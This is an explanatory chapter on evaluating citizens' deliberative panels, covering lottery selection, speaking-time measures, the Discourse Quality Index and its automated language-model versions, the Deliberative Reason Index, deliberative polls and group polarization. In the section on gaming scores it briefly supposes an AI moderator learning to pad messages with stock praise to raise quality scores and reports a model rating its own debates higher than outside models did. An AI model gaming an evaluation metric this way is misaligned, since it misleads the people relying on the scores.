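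| Which step is hardest to inspect? | Revision: why people changed their answers | Exchange: how far the stories steered people's judgements | Combination: how members would have ranked the discarded statements | Revision: whether the predicted people resemble the real ones |

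## Checking who takes part and how they talk

Just under 5% of the Danes invited to the animal welfare panel volunteered (491 people), so most had dropped out before the lottery for seats began. Evaluators therefore need to start checking who takes part before the first meeting.

### Selection by lottery

In a stratified lottery, organisers invite people at random and ask the volunteers about a few characteristics, such as age, gender and region. They give each group a quota of seats that matches its share of the population, then draw volunteers at random until every quota is full. This gives volunteers from groups that rarely volunteer a better chance of being selected. Suppose 491 people volunteer for 36 seats, and young men are 10% of the population but only 20 of the volunteers. Young men get four seats, so each has a one in five chance, while the average volunteer has about a one in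 14 chance.

Under the OECD's *Evaluation Guidelines for Representative Deliberative Processes* (2021), everyone should have an equal opportunity to be selected, and the final group should broadly resemble the population. These aims conflict a little when some people decline to take part, and the OECD accepts that organisers may need to oversample some groups.

Quotas don't remove refusal bias, which arises when people who accept differ from those who decline in ways the quotas don't cover. Suppose one Dane in ten feels strongly about animal welfare, and 15% of that group volunteer when invited, compared with 3.8% of everyone else. They would then make up about 30% of the volunteers. A lottery balanced by age, gender and region would give them about 11 of 36 seats, when a representative sample would give them about four. Organisers can reduce the bias by asking volunteers about their attitudes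 and setting quotas for those too, as Climate Assembly UK did with concern about climate change. Paying members and covering childcare also help, because some people decline for lack of money or time. Parry, in *The importance of foregrounding failures*, includes nonparticipants among those with something to contribute to an evaluation. A short survey of people who declined would be a cheap way to learn why.

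Setting a panel's agenda can restrict it as much as choosing its members. A panel that may only choose between two sizes of pig pen can't recommend keeping fewer pigs, even if its members were chosen by a fair lottery. The OECD wants the question to be neutral and stakeholders with diverse views to be able to review the design. An evaluator can ask who wrote the question, which wordings they rejected, and whether the members could change it.

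A lottery can't select pigs or people who aren't born yet, and few lotteries would include the German and Polish farmers who buy Danish piglets, although an export ban would affect them directly. The evaluator can list everyone the decision affects and note whether they had a seat, had somebody to speak for them, or had neither. A speaker is a weak substitute for a seat because she has no vote, and pigs can't correct her if she misrepresents them.

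### Speaking time and range of opinion

Having a seat doesn't mean that a member gets to speak. The simplest check is each member's share of the total speaking time, and the Gini coefficient summarises those shares in one number. For *n* members with speaking times *x*₁ to *x*ₙ and average time *x̄*, it is

$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

The coefficient is 0 if everybody speaks for the same amount of time and approaches 1 if one member of a large group does all the talking. Suppose five members speak for 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30 minutes. The differences between the ten pairs add up to 120, and the formula counts each pair twice, so *G* = 240 / (2 × 25 × 10) = 0.48.

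Leaving out silent members lowers the coefficient, which makes participation look more even. *From DQI to C-DQI* (Shizgal, Keinan and colleagues, 2026) computed it from the number of words per speaker in committee meetings of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. The most even meeting scored 0.20, but that figure covers only five of the eight participants. If the other three said nothing, including them raises the coefficient to (5 × 0.20 + 3) / 8 = 0.50.

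Unequal speaking shares can also have an innocent explanation. In a meeting about a broadcasting bill, the chair spoke 60.5% of the words, perhaps because she dominated the discussion or because she had to explain the bill. A member may speak for as long as everyone else and still be ignored.

An evaluator can measure the range of opinion by the mean pairwise distance between members' survey answers. Members all answer the same questions before the first meeting, and the evaluator takes the difference between each pair of members on each question, then averages over all questions and pairs. If four members answer a question about pen size with 0, 3, 7 and 10 on a scale from 0 to 10, the six differences are 3, 7, 10, 4, 7 and 3, and their mean is 5.7. A mean well below that of a random sample of the population suggests that the panel is missing some of the public's views.

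But a high figure doesn't guarantee variety. If two members answer 0 and two answer 10, the mean difference between pairs of members rises to 6.7, although the group has only two opinions. The evaluator should therefore also look at the individual answers, and remember that the survey can't reveal disagreements on topics it doesn't cover.

### The "diversity trumps ability" theorem

People want a varied panel partly because it is fair, but many also think variety makes a group better at solving problems. They often cite a 2004 theorem by the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page, usually under the slogan "diversity trumps ability".

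In their model, a problem has a finite number of possible solutions, of which one is best. A problem-solver starts from some solution and moves to the best one she can find from there. Members of a group take turns, each starting where another got stuck, until nobody can improve the result. Hong and Page assume the following:

- No solver ever makes a solution worse.
- No solver reaches the best solution from every starting point.
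- For every solution except the best, some solver can improve on it.
- One kind of solver has the highest average performance.

They then draw a large pool of solvers at random, and the same kind of solver can appear in it many times. The theorem states that, with probability 1, there are pool and group sizes for which a randomly drawn group outperforms a same-sized group of the pool's best individual performers.

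Suppose four barn designs are worth 40, 60, 80 and 100. A vet can get to the best design from any starting point except the one worth 80. A farmer can improve only the design worth 80, and turns it into the best one. Averaged over the four starting points, the vet scores 95 and the farmer 75. If half of a large pool are copies of the vet and half are copies of the farmer, the ten best performers are all copies of the vet, and as a group they still average 95. Ten people drawn at random will include both kinds 99.8% of the time, and a group with both kinds always reaches 100.

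The mathematician Abigail Thompson attacked the result in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* in 2014 and considered the theorem mathematically trivial. The example helps show why, since the "best" group loses because its ten members are identical, while the random group includes every kind of solver, among them the vet. Hong and Page had also run simulations in which random groups beat groups of the best performers, and Thompson attributed those results to randomness rather than diversity.

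One reply is that a simple proof can still make a useful point, in this case that people who think alike get stuck in the same places. In 2019, the philosopher Daniel Singer answered the objection about randomness by simulating groups chosen for the diversity of their methods. These groups did better than random ones, so diversity does help in the model. But Patrick Grim, Singer and colleagues found the same year that groups of the best performers often win when skill at one problem carries over to similar ones, as it probably does for many real problems.

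A bigger problem for a panel on pig farming is that everyone in the model agrees on how good each solution is. A vegan and a pig farmer might help each other find a way to prevent tail biting, because both can see whether it works. The theorem gives no reason to think they would make progress on how much a pig's comfort is worth, since each would see the other's improvement as a change for the worse.

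### The Discourse Quality Index

The Discourse Quality Index (DQI) is a scheme for coding what people say during a deliberation. Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues derived it in *Measuring Political Deliberation* (2003) from Habermas's discourse ethics, the theory behind his discourse principle. Coders read a transcript one speech at a time and code only the parts that contain a demand, meaning a proposal about what the group should or shouldn't decide. The index has seven categories, which Steenbergen and colleagues illustrated mainly with a House of Commons debate on women's issues from February 1998.

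Participation is 0 if a speaker objects to an interruption or a formal decision cuts her off, and 1 otherwise.

The level of justification is scored from 0 to 3. A speaker who gives no reason gets 0. A speaker who gives a reason without connecting it to the demand, or who only gives an illustration, gets 1. A speaker who gives one complete justification gets 2. The MP David Rendel got a 2 for arguing that separate taxation of men and women would help abused women find the courage to leave. A speaker who gives two complete justifications gets 3.

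Coders score the content of justifications as 0 for an appeal to the interests of a particular group, 1 for a neutral statement, and 2 for an appeal to the common good, whether the speaker means the greatest good for the greatest number or help for the least advantaged. One speech can get both a 0 and a 2.

Three categories measure respect. For respect toward the groups that a policy would help, a speaker scores 0 for making only negative remarks about them, 1 for making neither positive nor negative remarks, and 2 for making at least one positive remark. Respect toward other people's demands is scored the same way. For respect toward counterarguments, a speaker scores 0 for ignoring them, 1 for mentioning and disparaging them, 2 for mentioning them neutrally, and 3 for granting that at least one has some value.

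In the last category, constructive politics, speakers score 0 if they stick to their positions, 1 if they propose a compromise that belongs on another agenda, and 2 if they propose one that the meeting could adopt. For example, a Labour MP who supported a ban on hunting with dogs scores 2 for offering, during the debate, to let sheep farmers use dogs to flush out foxes for shooting.

Imagine a panel member who is answering Mr Holm, a farmer who wants to keep docking tails:

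> We should ask parliament to end all tail docking within two years. Pigs bite tails because they are bored and crowded. If farmers can't dock, they will have to give the pigs straw and room, and the pigs will suffer less. Mr Holm is right that bitten tails get infected. Our small farmers work hard, so I could accept four years for them.

| Category | Code | Maximum | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | 1 | 1 | Nobody cuts her off |
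| Level of justification | 2 | 3 | She connects the ban to less suffering, but doesn't quite explain why hard work justifies a delay |
| Content of justification | 0 | 2 | She mentions small farmers and makes no appeal to the common good |
| Respect toward groups | 2 | 2 | She praises the small farmers whom the delay would help |
| Respect toward demands | 1 | 2 | She neither praises nor insults Mr Holm's wish to keep docking |
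| Respect toward counterarguments | 3 | 3 | She grants his point about infection |
| Constructive politics | 2 | 2 | She offers a compromise that the panel could adopt |

The sum is 11 out of 15, or 73%, but no standard rule requires coders to add up all seven categories. Steenbergen and colleagues combine only categories that vary within a debate and correlate with each other. For the Commons debate, they added the level of justification, respect toward groups and a single point for any appeal to the common good, which would give this speech 4 out of 6, or 67%. They also tried adding respect toward counterarguments, which would give 7 out of 9, or 78%. They left out respect toward demands because it fell as the other scores rose in the nine speeches they could use to check this. So a speech's total can depend on the other speeches in the same debate.

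Coding the third row also requires a value judgement. The speaker's main reason is that pigs will suffer less. If the coder counts pigs among the least advantaged members of society, the code rises from 0 to 2 and the three-category score from 67% to 83%. The coding rules don't mention animals, so a vegan and a pig farmer might code the same speech differently.

Two coders judged the Commons debate independently and agreed on 461 of 504 judgements. Both had helped to design the index, though, and coders who hadn't might agree less. Steiner, Bächtiger and colleagues acknowledge in *Conclusion and research outlook* (2009) that a measure can pass reliability tests without being valid. Habermas wrote that the index captures "essential features of proper deliberation", but its designers left out sincerity, which he cared about, because nobody can observe it. Even a trusted score is hard to interpret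 because, as Bächtiger and Lindell point out, research on deliberation has not produced a threshold for high or low quality.

### Automated scoring

Coding by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. In 2024, Maike Behrendt and colleagues published AQuA, an early system for scoring online comments. It used small language models to score each comment on 20 criteria, and weighted each criterion by how closely experts' codes matched ordinary readers' impressions of quality. This was one way to combine the criteria into a single score, but it assumed that ordinary readers recognise good deliberation.

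Shizgal and colleagues, working mainly at Bar-Ilan University, went further in October 2026 and had a language model write the coding scheme as well. They call the resulting score the Computational Discourse Quality Index, or C-DQI, and they compared four kinds of codebook:

- an adapted version of the original DQI
- a top-down codebook, which Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote from academic papers on deliberation
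- a bottom-up codebook, which Gemini wrote from ten Knesset transcripts, with one version in English, one in Hebrew and one that the researchers merged and corrected
- a hybrid, which another Google tool wrote from the papers and the transcripts together

They then split 100 other transcripts of committee meetings on bills into 700 segments of up to 1,500 words. Six language models scored every segment in every category. The C-DQI is the plain average over segments, categories and models, so every category counts equally.

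The researchers measured reliability by how well the six models agreed, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. To check validity, they compared the scores with a proxy for the quality of each discussion, using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the meetings in the same order.

| Codebook | Agreement between models | Rank correlation with the proxy |
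|---|---|---|
| Adapted DQI | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| Top-down | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Bottom-up (three versions) | 0.57 to 0.58 | 0.59 to 0.62 |
| Hybrid | 0.46 | 0.61 |

Shizgal and colleagues conclude that the bottom-up codebooks are more reliable without being less valid. Agreement between the models was highest on procedural decorum, where it reached 0.83 in one of the bottom-up codebooks, and lowest on the level of justification, where it was 0.20 with the top-down codebook and 0.08 with the adapted DQI. But the bottom-up codebooks have no category for justification, so they may be more reliable partly because they leave out the hardest category. The adapted DQI was also at a disadvantage, because its designers meant it for judging one speaker at a time, and a 1,500-word segment usually contains many.

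Agreement between models would be good evidence of validity only if the models made different mistakes. The researchers expect different mistakes because different companies built the models on different data. But those data probably overlap a great deal, and all six models could favor calm, tidy prose. They would then agree closely because they were all judging how calm and tidy the meetings were.

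The proxy has a similar weakness, because it is also a model's rating. GPT-6-luna, an OpenAI model, read every run of three consecutive turns, 36,341 in all, and marked each as positive or negative deliberation. A meeting's proxy score is the share of its runs marked positive. So the correlations mostly show that six models, one of them also from OpenAI, roughly agree with a seventh. If they all mistake courtesy for quality, that shared error will produce a high correlation.

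Some human judgements support the proxy. Experts marked 162 of the short exchanges, and GPT-6-luna matched their marks on 82% of a test set of 50. The test set was small, and the researchers had discarded the exchanges on which the experts disagreed, which were probably the difficult ones. The check is also weak evidence about whole meetings, since a discussion can consist of pleasant exchanges and still never address the main issue. The evidence would be more convincing if people read entire transcripts and ranked the meetings without seeing any model's scores.

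### The OECD guidelines as a working checklist

Transcripts don't show who wrote the question or whether the government replied. The OECD's guidelines cover the whole process in three steps: the design, the deliberation and what happens afterwards. The table lists the main criteria as questions.

| Step | Question | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Did the authority say how it would use the recommendations? | The mandate |
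| Design | Is the question neutral, and who reviewed it? | Planning documents, interviews |
| Design | Does the group resemble the population? | Members' details and census data |
| Deliberation | Did the evidence cover a wide range of views, and could members ask for more? | Briefing materials, member survey |
| Deliberation | Could everyone speak, and did moderators stay neutral? | Observation, transcripts |
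| Deliberation | Did members give reasons and weigh trade-offs? | Observation, transcripts |
| Deliberation | Did members have the final say over the wording, and could a minority publish its own view? | The final report, member survey |
| Afterwards | Did the authority accept each recommendation or explain why not? | The official response |
| Afterwards | Does anybody report on progress? | Public progress reports |

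It also matters who answers these questions. Among the processes the OECD reviewed in 2020, members' own reports were the most common form of evaluation, at 67%, and only 7% had an independent evaluation. Members know whether they felt heard, but most have no other panel to compare theirs with. The OECD therefore treats independent evaluation as the gold standard, particularly for processes of four days or more, which would include the Danish panel's five meetings.

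The criteria have no weights, so an evaluator who finds excellent moderation and a biased briefing has to decide how much each matters. She would do better to report the two findings separately than to average them, because good moderation doesn't correct a biased briefing.

### How high scores can mislead

In the Commons debate, all 56 speeches scored 0 for constructive politics because nobody attempted a compromise. Yet the average speech scored 4 out of 6 on the three-category index, which leaves out constructive politics because those scores didn't vary. A debate can therefore score fairly well on this index even if no speaker changes position.

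*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case, in which groups of six language-model agents debated Korean policy. In ordinary debates, 47% of the agents changed sides. In others, none did, yet two other models scored those debates slightly higher for justification (1.98 against 1.94 out of 3) and much higher for respect (1.95 against 1.25 out of 2). Agents that saw only their own earlier speeches also scored at least as well on justification, respect and the common good as agents in a real exchange. Human coders might have noticed that the agents weren't replying to each other, but most of the DQI's categories don't require coders to check for this.

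*Disentangling Diversity in Deliberative Democracy* (Bächtiger, Niemeyer and colleagues, 2010), co-written by three of the DQI's four designers, describes further problems with the index. A clever speaker can score higher by hiding a weak argument among many reasons, while people who understand each other well may score lower because they leave out obvious steps. Apparent respect can be mere etiquette, especially in upper chambers with strong norms of civility. It is also easy to fake, because the coding rules let one compliment outweigh any number of insults. The designers chose this cruder rule because they had found that coders agreed less when judging the balance of positive and negative remarks.

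Critics such as Lynn Sanders and Iris Marion Young object that calm argument suits people who are used to it, and that testimony, storytelling and rhetoric also belong in deliberation. The DQI does put people who speak in these other ways at a disadvantage. A barn worker who describes what a bitten tail looks like, and leaves her listeners to draw the conclusion, will usually score 1 for justification. If she is angry and calls the industry's proposal disgusting, she scores 0 for respect toward it.

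The Knesset codebooks show that writing the categories from transcripts doesn't solve this problem. The English version lists bereaved parents confronting lawmakers as an example of high emotional tension, under a category called emotional regulation. The Hebrew version has a category for empathy and describes a committee halting its work to hear the families of hostages and the bereaved. The same model wrote both from the same ten transcripts, so the language of the prompt may have affected whether grief counts against a meeting.

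If every kind of speech counts as deliberation, however, the word means little, and even a threat could qualify. Bächtiger and colleagues suggest dividing a discussion into stages. Members could use stories and anger to draw attention to a problem in one stage, as long as they weigh the resulting claims by argument in at least one other. This seems a sensible compromise. An evaluator could give credit for testimony in the stage where members learn about the problem, and apply the DQI only to the stage where they decide.

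Scores become even less trustworthy once speakers know what earns them. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) describes an experiment that adapted the DQI to online chat and replaced participation with engagement. Participants whose message volume was in the top quarter of their condition received a bonus. Because every condition had the bonus, it may not bias the comparison between them, but a high engagement score is weak evidence of how people would talk without the money. An AI speaker can also have an advantage when the same model scores it. In the Korean study, GPT-6-sol rated the justifications in its own debates at 2.75 out of 3, while the two outside models gave them 1.95. An AI moderator trained on DQI scores might learn to add phrases such as "you raise an important point" to every message.

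An evaluator can make her measures harder to game by keeping some of them secret until the meetings are over and by having people code a sample of the speeches by hand. She also needs evidence from outside the transcript, because a member can give two complete justifications and praise an opponent without reconsidering anything. Only the member's answers before and after the meetings can show whether her reasons and preferences changed together, which the Deliberative Reason Index tries to measure.

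## Measuring what deliberation does to reasons and opinions

People who deliberate together can come to agree on how reasons bear on the options without agreeing on which option to choose. Political scientists call this shared understanding meta-consensus. For example, a vegan and a pig farmer can spend 32 hours on the same panel and still want different laws at the end. Yet both might accept that larger pens help pigs and cost farmers money, and that anyone who gives a pig's comfort great weight should therefore want larger pens. The farmer votes against them because he gives the pigs' comfort less weight.

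John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer developed the idea of meta-consensus in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals* (2006) and distinguished several forms of it. People can accept that a value they don't share is legitimate, that a belief they doubt is credible, or that a dispute is about a certain set of options.

Meta-consensus is a more informative target than opinion change. If half a panel switches sides, the members may have heard a good argument or given in to a loud neighbour. *How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an environmentalist who surprises her group by supporting nuclear power. She explains that she now thinks climate change poses greater risks than reactors. The others may still oppose reactors, but they can see which judgement about risk separates them from her.

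### The Deliberative Reason Index

The Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) is an attempt to measure meta-consensus. Before and after the meetings, each member privately rates about 20 to 40 statements, called considerations, and ranks a short list of policies. One case in *How Deliberation Happens* is a citizens' jury on a rough road through the Daintree rainforest in Australia. The considerations included the claim that erosion from the road was damaging coral reefs, and the policies ranged from sealing the road to closing it.

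The evaluator then calculates two rank correlations for each pair of members, one for their considerations and one for their preferences among the policies. A rank correlation ranges from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. For five policies, it is 1 minus a twentieth of the sum of the squared differences in rank. If two people's rankings differ only in that their first and second choices are swapped, their correlation is 1 − 2/20 = 0.9.

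If the members share an understanding of the issue, the two correlations should be similar. People who see the issue alike should want similar policies, and people who see it differently should want different ones. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, gives the index as

$$\text{DRI} = 1 - \frac{2}{m}\sum_{i<j} |c_{ij} - p_{ij}|$$

where *m* is the number of pairs, *c* is a pair's correlation on considerations and *p* is its correlation on preferences. In other words, the index is 1 minus twice the average gap between the two correlations. Here is an invented panel of three:

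| Pair | Considerations before | Preferences before | Gap before | Considerations after | Preferences after | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan and vet | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Vet and farmer | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Vegan and farmer | −0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.5 | −0.4 | 0.1 |

The average gap falls from 0.6 before the meetings to 0.1 after them, so the index rises from 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 to 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. But the members now agree less about policy. Their average correlation on preferences has fallen from 0.33 to 0.13, mostly because the vegan and the farmer used to rank the policies in fairly similar orders, despite their opposite views about pigs, and no longer do. Someone who looked only at votes might conclude that the panel had made things worse.

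The index can fall as low as −3, not −1 as Flechtner states. If two people agree on every consideration but rank the policies in opposite orders, their two correlations differ by 2, the largest possible gap, and the formula gives 1 − 2 × 2 = −3. This matters little in practice, since Niemeyer and colleagues find that most groups score between 0 and 1. They describe the gap geometrically, by plotting each pair of people as a point and measuring its distance from the diagonal on which the two correlations are equal. That distance is the gap divided by √2, so the two measures differ only in scale.

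Comparing scores across studies takes more care, partly because the studies may have used different formulas. The software package *deliberr* (Kreia Umbelino and Veri, 2026) offers an "original" and an "adjusted" formula for the index and uses the adjusted one by default. Scores are also strictly comparable only if the groups answered the same survey. A Danish panel on pigs that scored 0.6 wouldn't necessarily have reasoned better than a German panel on nutrition that scored 0.5.

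### Nineteen deliberations

Niemeyer and colleagues collected all 19 forums for which they had suitable data. Seventeen were mini-publics and two brought together stakeholders. All took place in Western countries, and the topics ranged from a bridge in Fremantle to genome editing.

The index rose in 16 of the 19. Their statistical model puts the average rise at about 0.11. The jury on the rainforest road had by far the largest rise, from −0.07 to 0.49. Its 12 members agreed fairly well about the forest from the start, but campaigners on both sides had made misleading claims about the road, and the jurors' preferences initially reflected those campaigns more than their own views of the forest.

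Two control groups only filled in the surveys. The index fell from 0.40 to 0.28 in one and rose from 0.43 to 0.45 in the other, so answering the questions twice doesn't seem to raise it. But the two groups had only 39 members in total. For the deliberating groups, the analysis covers 387 of 722 participants, including 52 of 152 in the Australian Citizens' Parliament, where the index fell. If people who found the discussion confusing were less likely to complete both surveys, the true gains are smaller.

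The best predictor of a gain was how much effort the organisers put into group building at the start. Niemeyer and colleagues sort this effort into five levels. The averages in this table come from their scores for each forum.

| Group building | Forums | Average change in DRI |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Almost none | 1 | −0.13 |
| 2. Formal introductions | 3 | 0.04 |
| 3. A briefing on how to deliberate | 4 | 0.13 |
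| 4. Members work out their own rules | 10 | 0.20 |
| 5. The same, plus mindfulness training | 1 | 0.24 |

The pattern is strikingly regular, though the top and bottom rows contain one forum each. The paper's regression estimates an effect of 0.076 per level, but it relates group building to members' scores at both times rather than to the change between them, so the simple averages are probably more direct evidence. The forums were not assigned to levels at random, and organisers who let members write their own rules may also choose better speakers or handle the final vote differently. The best comparison comes from a study of begging policy in Uppsala that used the same survey for groups at two levels. The group with a briefing gained 0.19 and the group at the highest level gained 0.24, a small difference.

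Age, gender and education predicted very little, and longer forums did no better than shorter ones. Complexity seemed to lower the index mainly where group building was weak. For a forum that advises a government, the estimates imply that one more point of complexity on a four-point scale lowers the index by 0.24 if there is almost no group building, but by only 0.06 if members work out their own rules. These figures are fragile because the model fits six forum-level terms to only 16 forums.

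On complex issues, forums with more influence over policy tended to score lower on the index. Niemeyer and colleagues suspect that members start to behave strategically when they are close to power. In a forum on climate change, some of the firmest sceptics behaved strategically while decision-makers were present, and left once they realised they wouldn't prevail. The forum's score then improved. An evaluator therefore needs to know who dropped out, because a group can become more consistent by losing members who disagree.

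It is also unclear how much of a gain comes from talking. Members answered the second survey at the end of the event, after they had also read briefings and questioned experts. In *When Does Deliberation Begin?* (2003), Robert Goodin and Niemeyer found that the attitudes of the rainforest road jurors changed more while they were gathering information than during the formal discussion. So the jury's gain, the largest of the 19, may owe more to what the jurors learned than to how they argued.

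### Consistent and wrong

A group can score highly on the DRI and still be badly mistaken. Suppose every member of a panel believes that tail docking is painless. Their policy rankings can fit their considerations perfectly, and they can recommend that farmers continue docking. The index doesn't measure whether a consideration is true. Its designers intended this, because they wanted a measure that doesn't require the evaluator to know the right answer.

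A sect whose members all gave the leader's answer to every question would score even higher, because all the correlations would be 1 and so would the index. Niemeyer and colleagues reply that pressure to conform would usually lower the index, since people would conform on policy without changing their considerations. They concede that the index would rise if people conformed on both, but they point out that members answer in private, and that in their data even the pairs who still disagreed about both moved closer to the diagonal.

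Kreia Umbelino and Veri's software includes a permutation test that helps with this by comparing the group's score with the scores from random rearrangements of the data. If the test randomly reassigns the members' policy rankings among them, the sect still scores 1 every time, so its perfect score is no evidence that anyone's conclusions follow from their reasons.

A more basic objection is that, even when people reason well, their differences over policy aren't always proportional to the differences in their reasons. Two people might agree on 29 of 30 statements about pig farming and disagree only about whether it is wrong to kill animals for food. They could sensibly rank the policies in opposite orders, and the index would count this as poor reasoning. Weighting the important statements more heavily would help, but somebody would have to decide which ones are important.

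The score also depends on which statements the survey includes. If the organisers include no statement about the people who work in slaughterhouses, a member who cares mostly about those workers will look inconsistent. An evaluator can reduce this problem by letting people on each side propose statements before the first survey. Even when the score is high, the evaluator still needs to check the most influential factual claims against the evidence separately.

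### What deliberative polls have found

Deliberative polls provide the most evidence on how opinions change, because participants answer the same questions before and after the event. In the best-known recent example, America in One Room, 523 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend near Dallas in September 2019 discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. A control group of 844 answered the same questions without attending.

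Fishkin and three colleagues reported the results in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021). Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the proposals that had divided them most. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the country legally fell from roughly 80% to 40%. Democratic support for a federal minimum wage of $15 an hour fell from roughly 80% to 60%. Each party's supporters also warmed to the other party by more than ten points on a scale from 0 to 100.

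The control group makes it unlikely that that month's news caused these changes. It does less to rule out the possibility that people willing to spend a weekend arguing with strangers are unusually open to persuasion. If they are, the result is a poor guide to what the whole electorate would think after a similar weekend, which is what Fishkin wants it to show.

About a year later, the researchers surveyed both groups again. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), Fishkin and colleagues report that the participants still differed from the control group in how they intended to vote and how they voted. The researchers attribute this to greater political engagement. That is an impressive effect for one weekend, but people can stay interested in politics without keeping the opinions they left Dallas with.

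Participants in deliberative polls usually learn something as well. *Considered Opinions* (2002), by Robert Luskin, Fishkin and Roger Jowell, reports that participants in a 1994 British poll on crime answered more factual questions correctly at the end. The share who thought that sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to reduce crime fell from 57% to 38%. Knowledge is one of the few things in this field that an evaluator can mark right or wrong. But a quiz covers only the facts its writers thought of, and participants can score very well on a quiz about their briefing even if the briefing was one-sided.

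A poll in and around New Haven, Connecticut, helps separate the effect of discussion from the effects of the rest of the event. Half the participants discussed the local airport first and the sharing of tax revenue between towns second, and the other half did the reverse. The researchers surveyed them between the two discussions, so they could compare people who had discussed an issue with people who had read the same briefing but not yet discussed it. Cynthia Farrar and colleagues report in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (2010) that discussion affected opinions about revenue sharing much more than opinions about the airport. People in the area had been arguing about the airport for years and had presumably heard most of the arguments already.

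### Preferences that fit on one scale

Deliberation might also help a group that has to vote. Suppose three people rank three pen sizes:

- The first prefers small to medium, and medium to large.
- The second prefers medium to large, and large to small.
- The third prefers large to small, and small to medium, because she thinks that medium pens would cost money without doing much for the pigs.

Small beats medium by two votes to one, medium beats large, and large beats small. Whichever size the group picks, a majority would prefer a different one. Condorcet discovered such cycles in the 18th century, and some political scientists think the cycles make talk of "the will of the people" meaningless.

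A cycle like this can't occur if preferences are single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked when the options can be arranged on one scale so that each person has a favourite and likes other options less the further they are from it in either direction. The third person breaks the pattern because she ranks the middle option last. If she decides that medium pens would help the pigs after all, and ranks large first, medium second and small last, medium beats both other options, even though the three people still have different favourites.

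Christian List, Luskin, Fishkin and Iain McLean looked for this effect in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013). For each deliberative poll, they calculated the largest share of participants whose rankings were all single-peaked on the same scale. This share, which rises from two thirds to one in the example, increased on average after deliberation in the polls. The increase was larger for issues that had received little public attention, and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. It wasn't simply a by-product of people coming to agree, because agreement didn't generally increase.

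This is a form of meta-consensus, since people agree on what the choice is about. But it may not always be a sign of better reasoning. The third person's original ranking was sensible if medium pens do nothing for pigs. And whoever designs a briefing can encourage everyone to see the issue on one scale, such as cost, by leaving out considerations that don't fit on it.

### Group polarization

In *The Law of Group Polarization* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that discussion often makes groups more extreme. Psychologists had found many times that after a discussion, group members tend to move further in the direction they already leaned. For example, a group that mildly favours stricter welfare rules will tend to favour them strongly after talking.

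Sunstein gives two main explanations. People want others to think well of them, so they adjust their position when they see where the group stands. They also hear a lopsided set of arguments. Suppose six people each know three arguments for larger pens that none of the others know, and all six know the same argument against. After they share what they know, each has 18 arguments for and one against, and they become more confident, even though nobody has pressured or lied to anyone.

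David Schkade, Sunstein and Reid Hastie tested this in Colorado in 2005 and published the results as *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007). They recruited about 60 people from Boulder, a liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a conservative one, and checked that they fitted their city's reputation. In small groups from their own city, the participants discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples, and tried to reach a group decision on each. Their private answers afterwards showed that the liberals had become more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. Views within each group also varied less than before.

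America in One Room is compatible with Sunstein's law, although it seems to show the opposite. The law is about groups that already lean one way. A table with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats may have no clear lean to exaggerate, and its members hear arguments from both sides. The small groups in deliberative polls that happened to lean one way at the start are therefore more informative. Luskin, Gaurav Sood, Fishkin and Kyu Hahn studied these in *Deliberative Distortions?* (2022), using 2,601 combinations of a group and an issue from 21 polls. They found no routine polarization, and if anything a faint tendency towards moderation.

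Unlike the Colorado experiment, the polls have mixed groups, balanced briefings, trained moderators and competing experts, and participants don't have to reach a joint decision. Experiments in Finland help to show which of these differences matter. In one, reported in *Does Enclave Deliberation Polarize Opinions?* (2015), Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä grouped opponents of immigration together, but gave them balanced information, a moderator and rules for discussion. The participants became more favourable to immigration.

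Kim Strandberg, Staffan Himmelroos and Grönlund then varied the discussion rules in *Do Discussions in Like-Minded Groups Necessarily Lead to More Extreme Opinions?* (2019). Like-minded groups that talked freely about the status of the Swedish language in Finland became more extreme, while similar groups with a facilitator and rules did not. So a mixed group helps, but where one isn't possible, good facilitation can apparently provide much of the same benefit. This is somewhat encouraging for a panel drawn from a society with a shared blind spot. A facilitator can make sure that members consider every argument in the briefing, but not one that nobody in the society has thought of.

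Group polarization is a reason to distrust a change in a group's opinion because it pushes groups further in whichever direction they already lean, whether or not that direction is towards the truth. But movement towards an extreme is not a defect in itself, since the abolitionists also held an extreme position in their time.

### Groups of language models

Some researchers have proposed using language models to simulate citizens' deliberation or to speak for absent people. Flechtner tested how well groups of models deliberate. Groups of five language-model agents took the DRI survey, discussed a topic for two rounds and took the survey again. The 12 topics came from real citizens' assemblies whose members had answered the same surveys. The study covered 11 combinations of models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, the leading models of late 2025, which newer ones have since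 overtaken.

In 660 of the 1,980 runs, the agents took the survey twice without a discussion, to show how much their answers varied anyway. In another 660, they received a short instruction to deliberate. In the rest, they were also told to give reasons, consider other perspectives and avoid premature consensus. The table compares people with this last group of agents, except that the figure for the quality of talk, which comes from the automated scorer AQuA, covers all 1,320 discussions.

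| Measure | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of talk, from 0 to 4 | 2.98 | 2.94 |
| Rise in DRI | 0.099 | 0.029 |
| Diversity of answers before discussion | 18.8 | 6.5 |
| Change in diversity | −1.2 | +0.3 |

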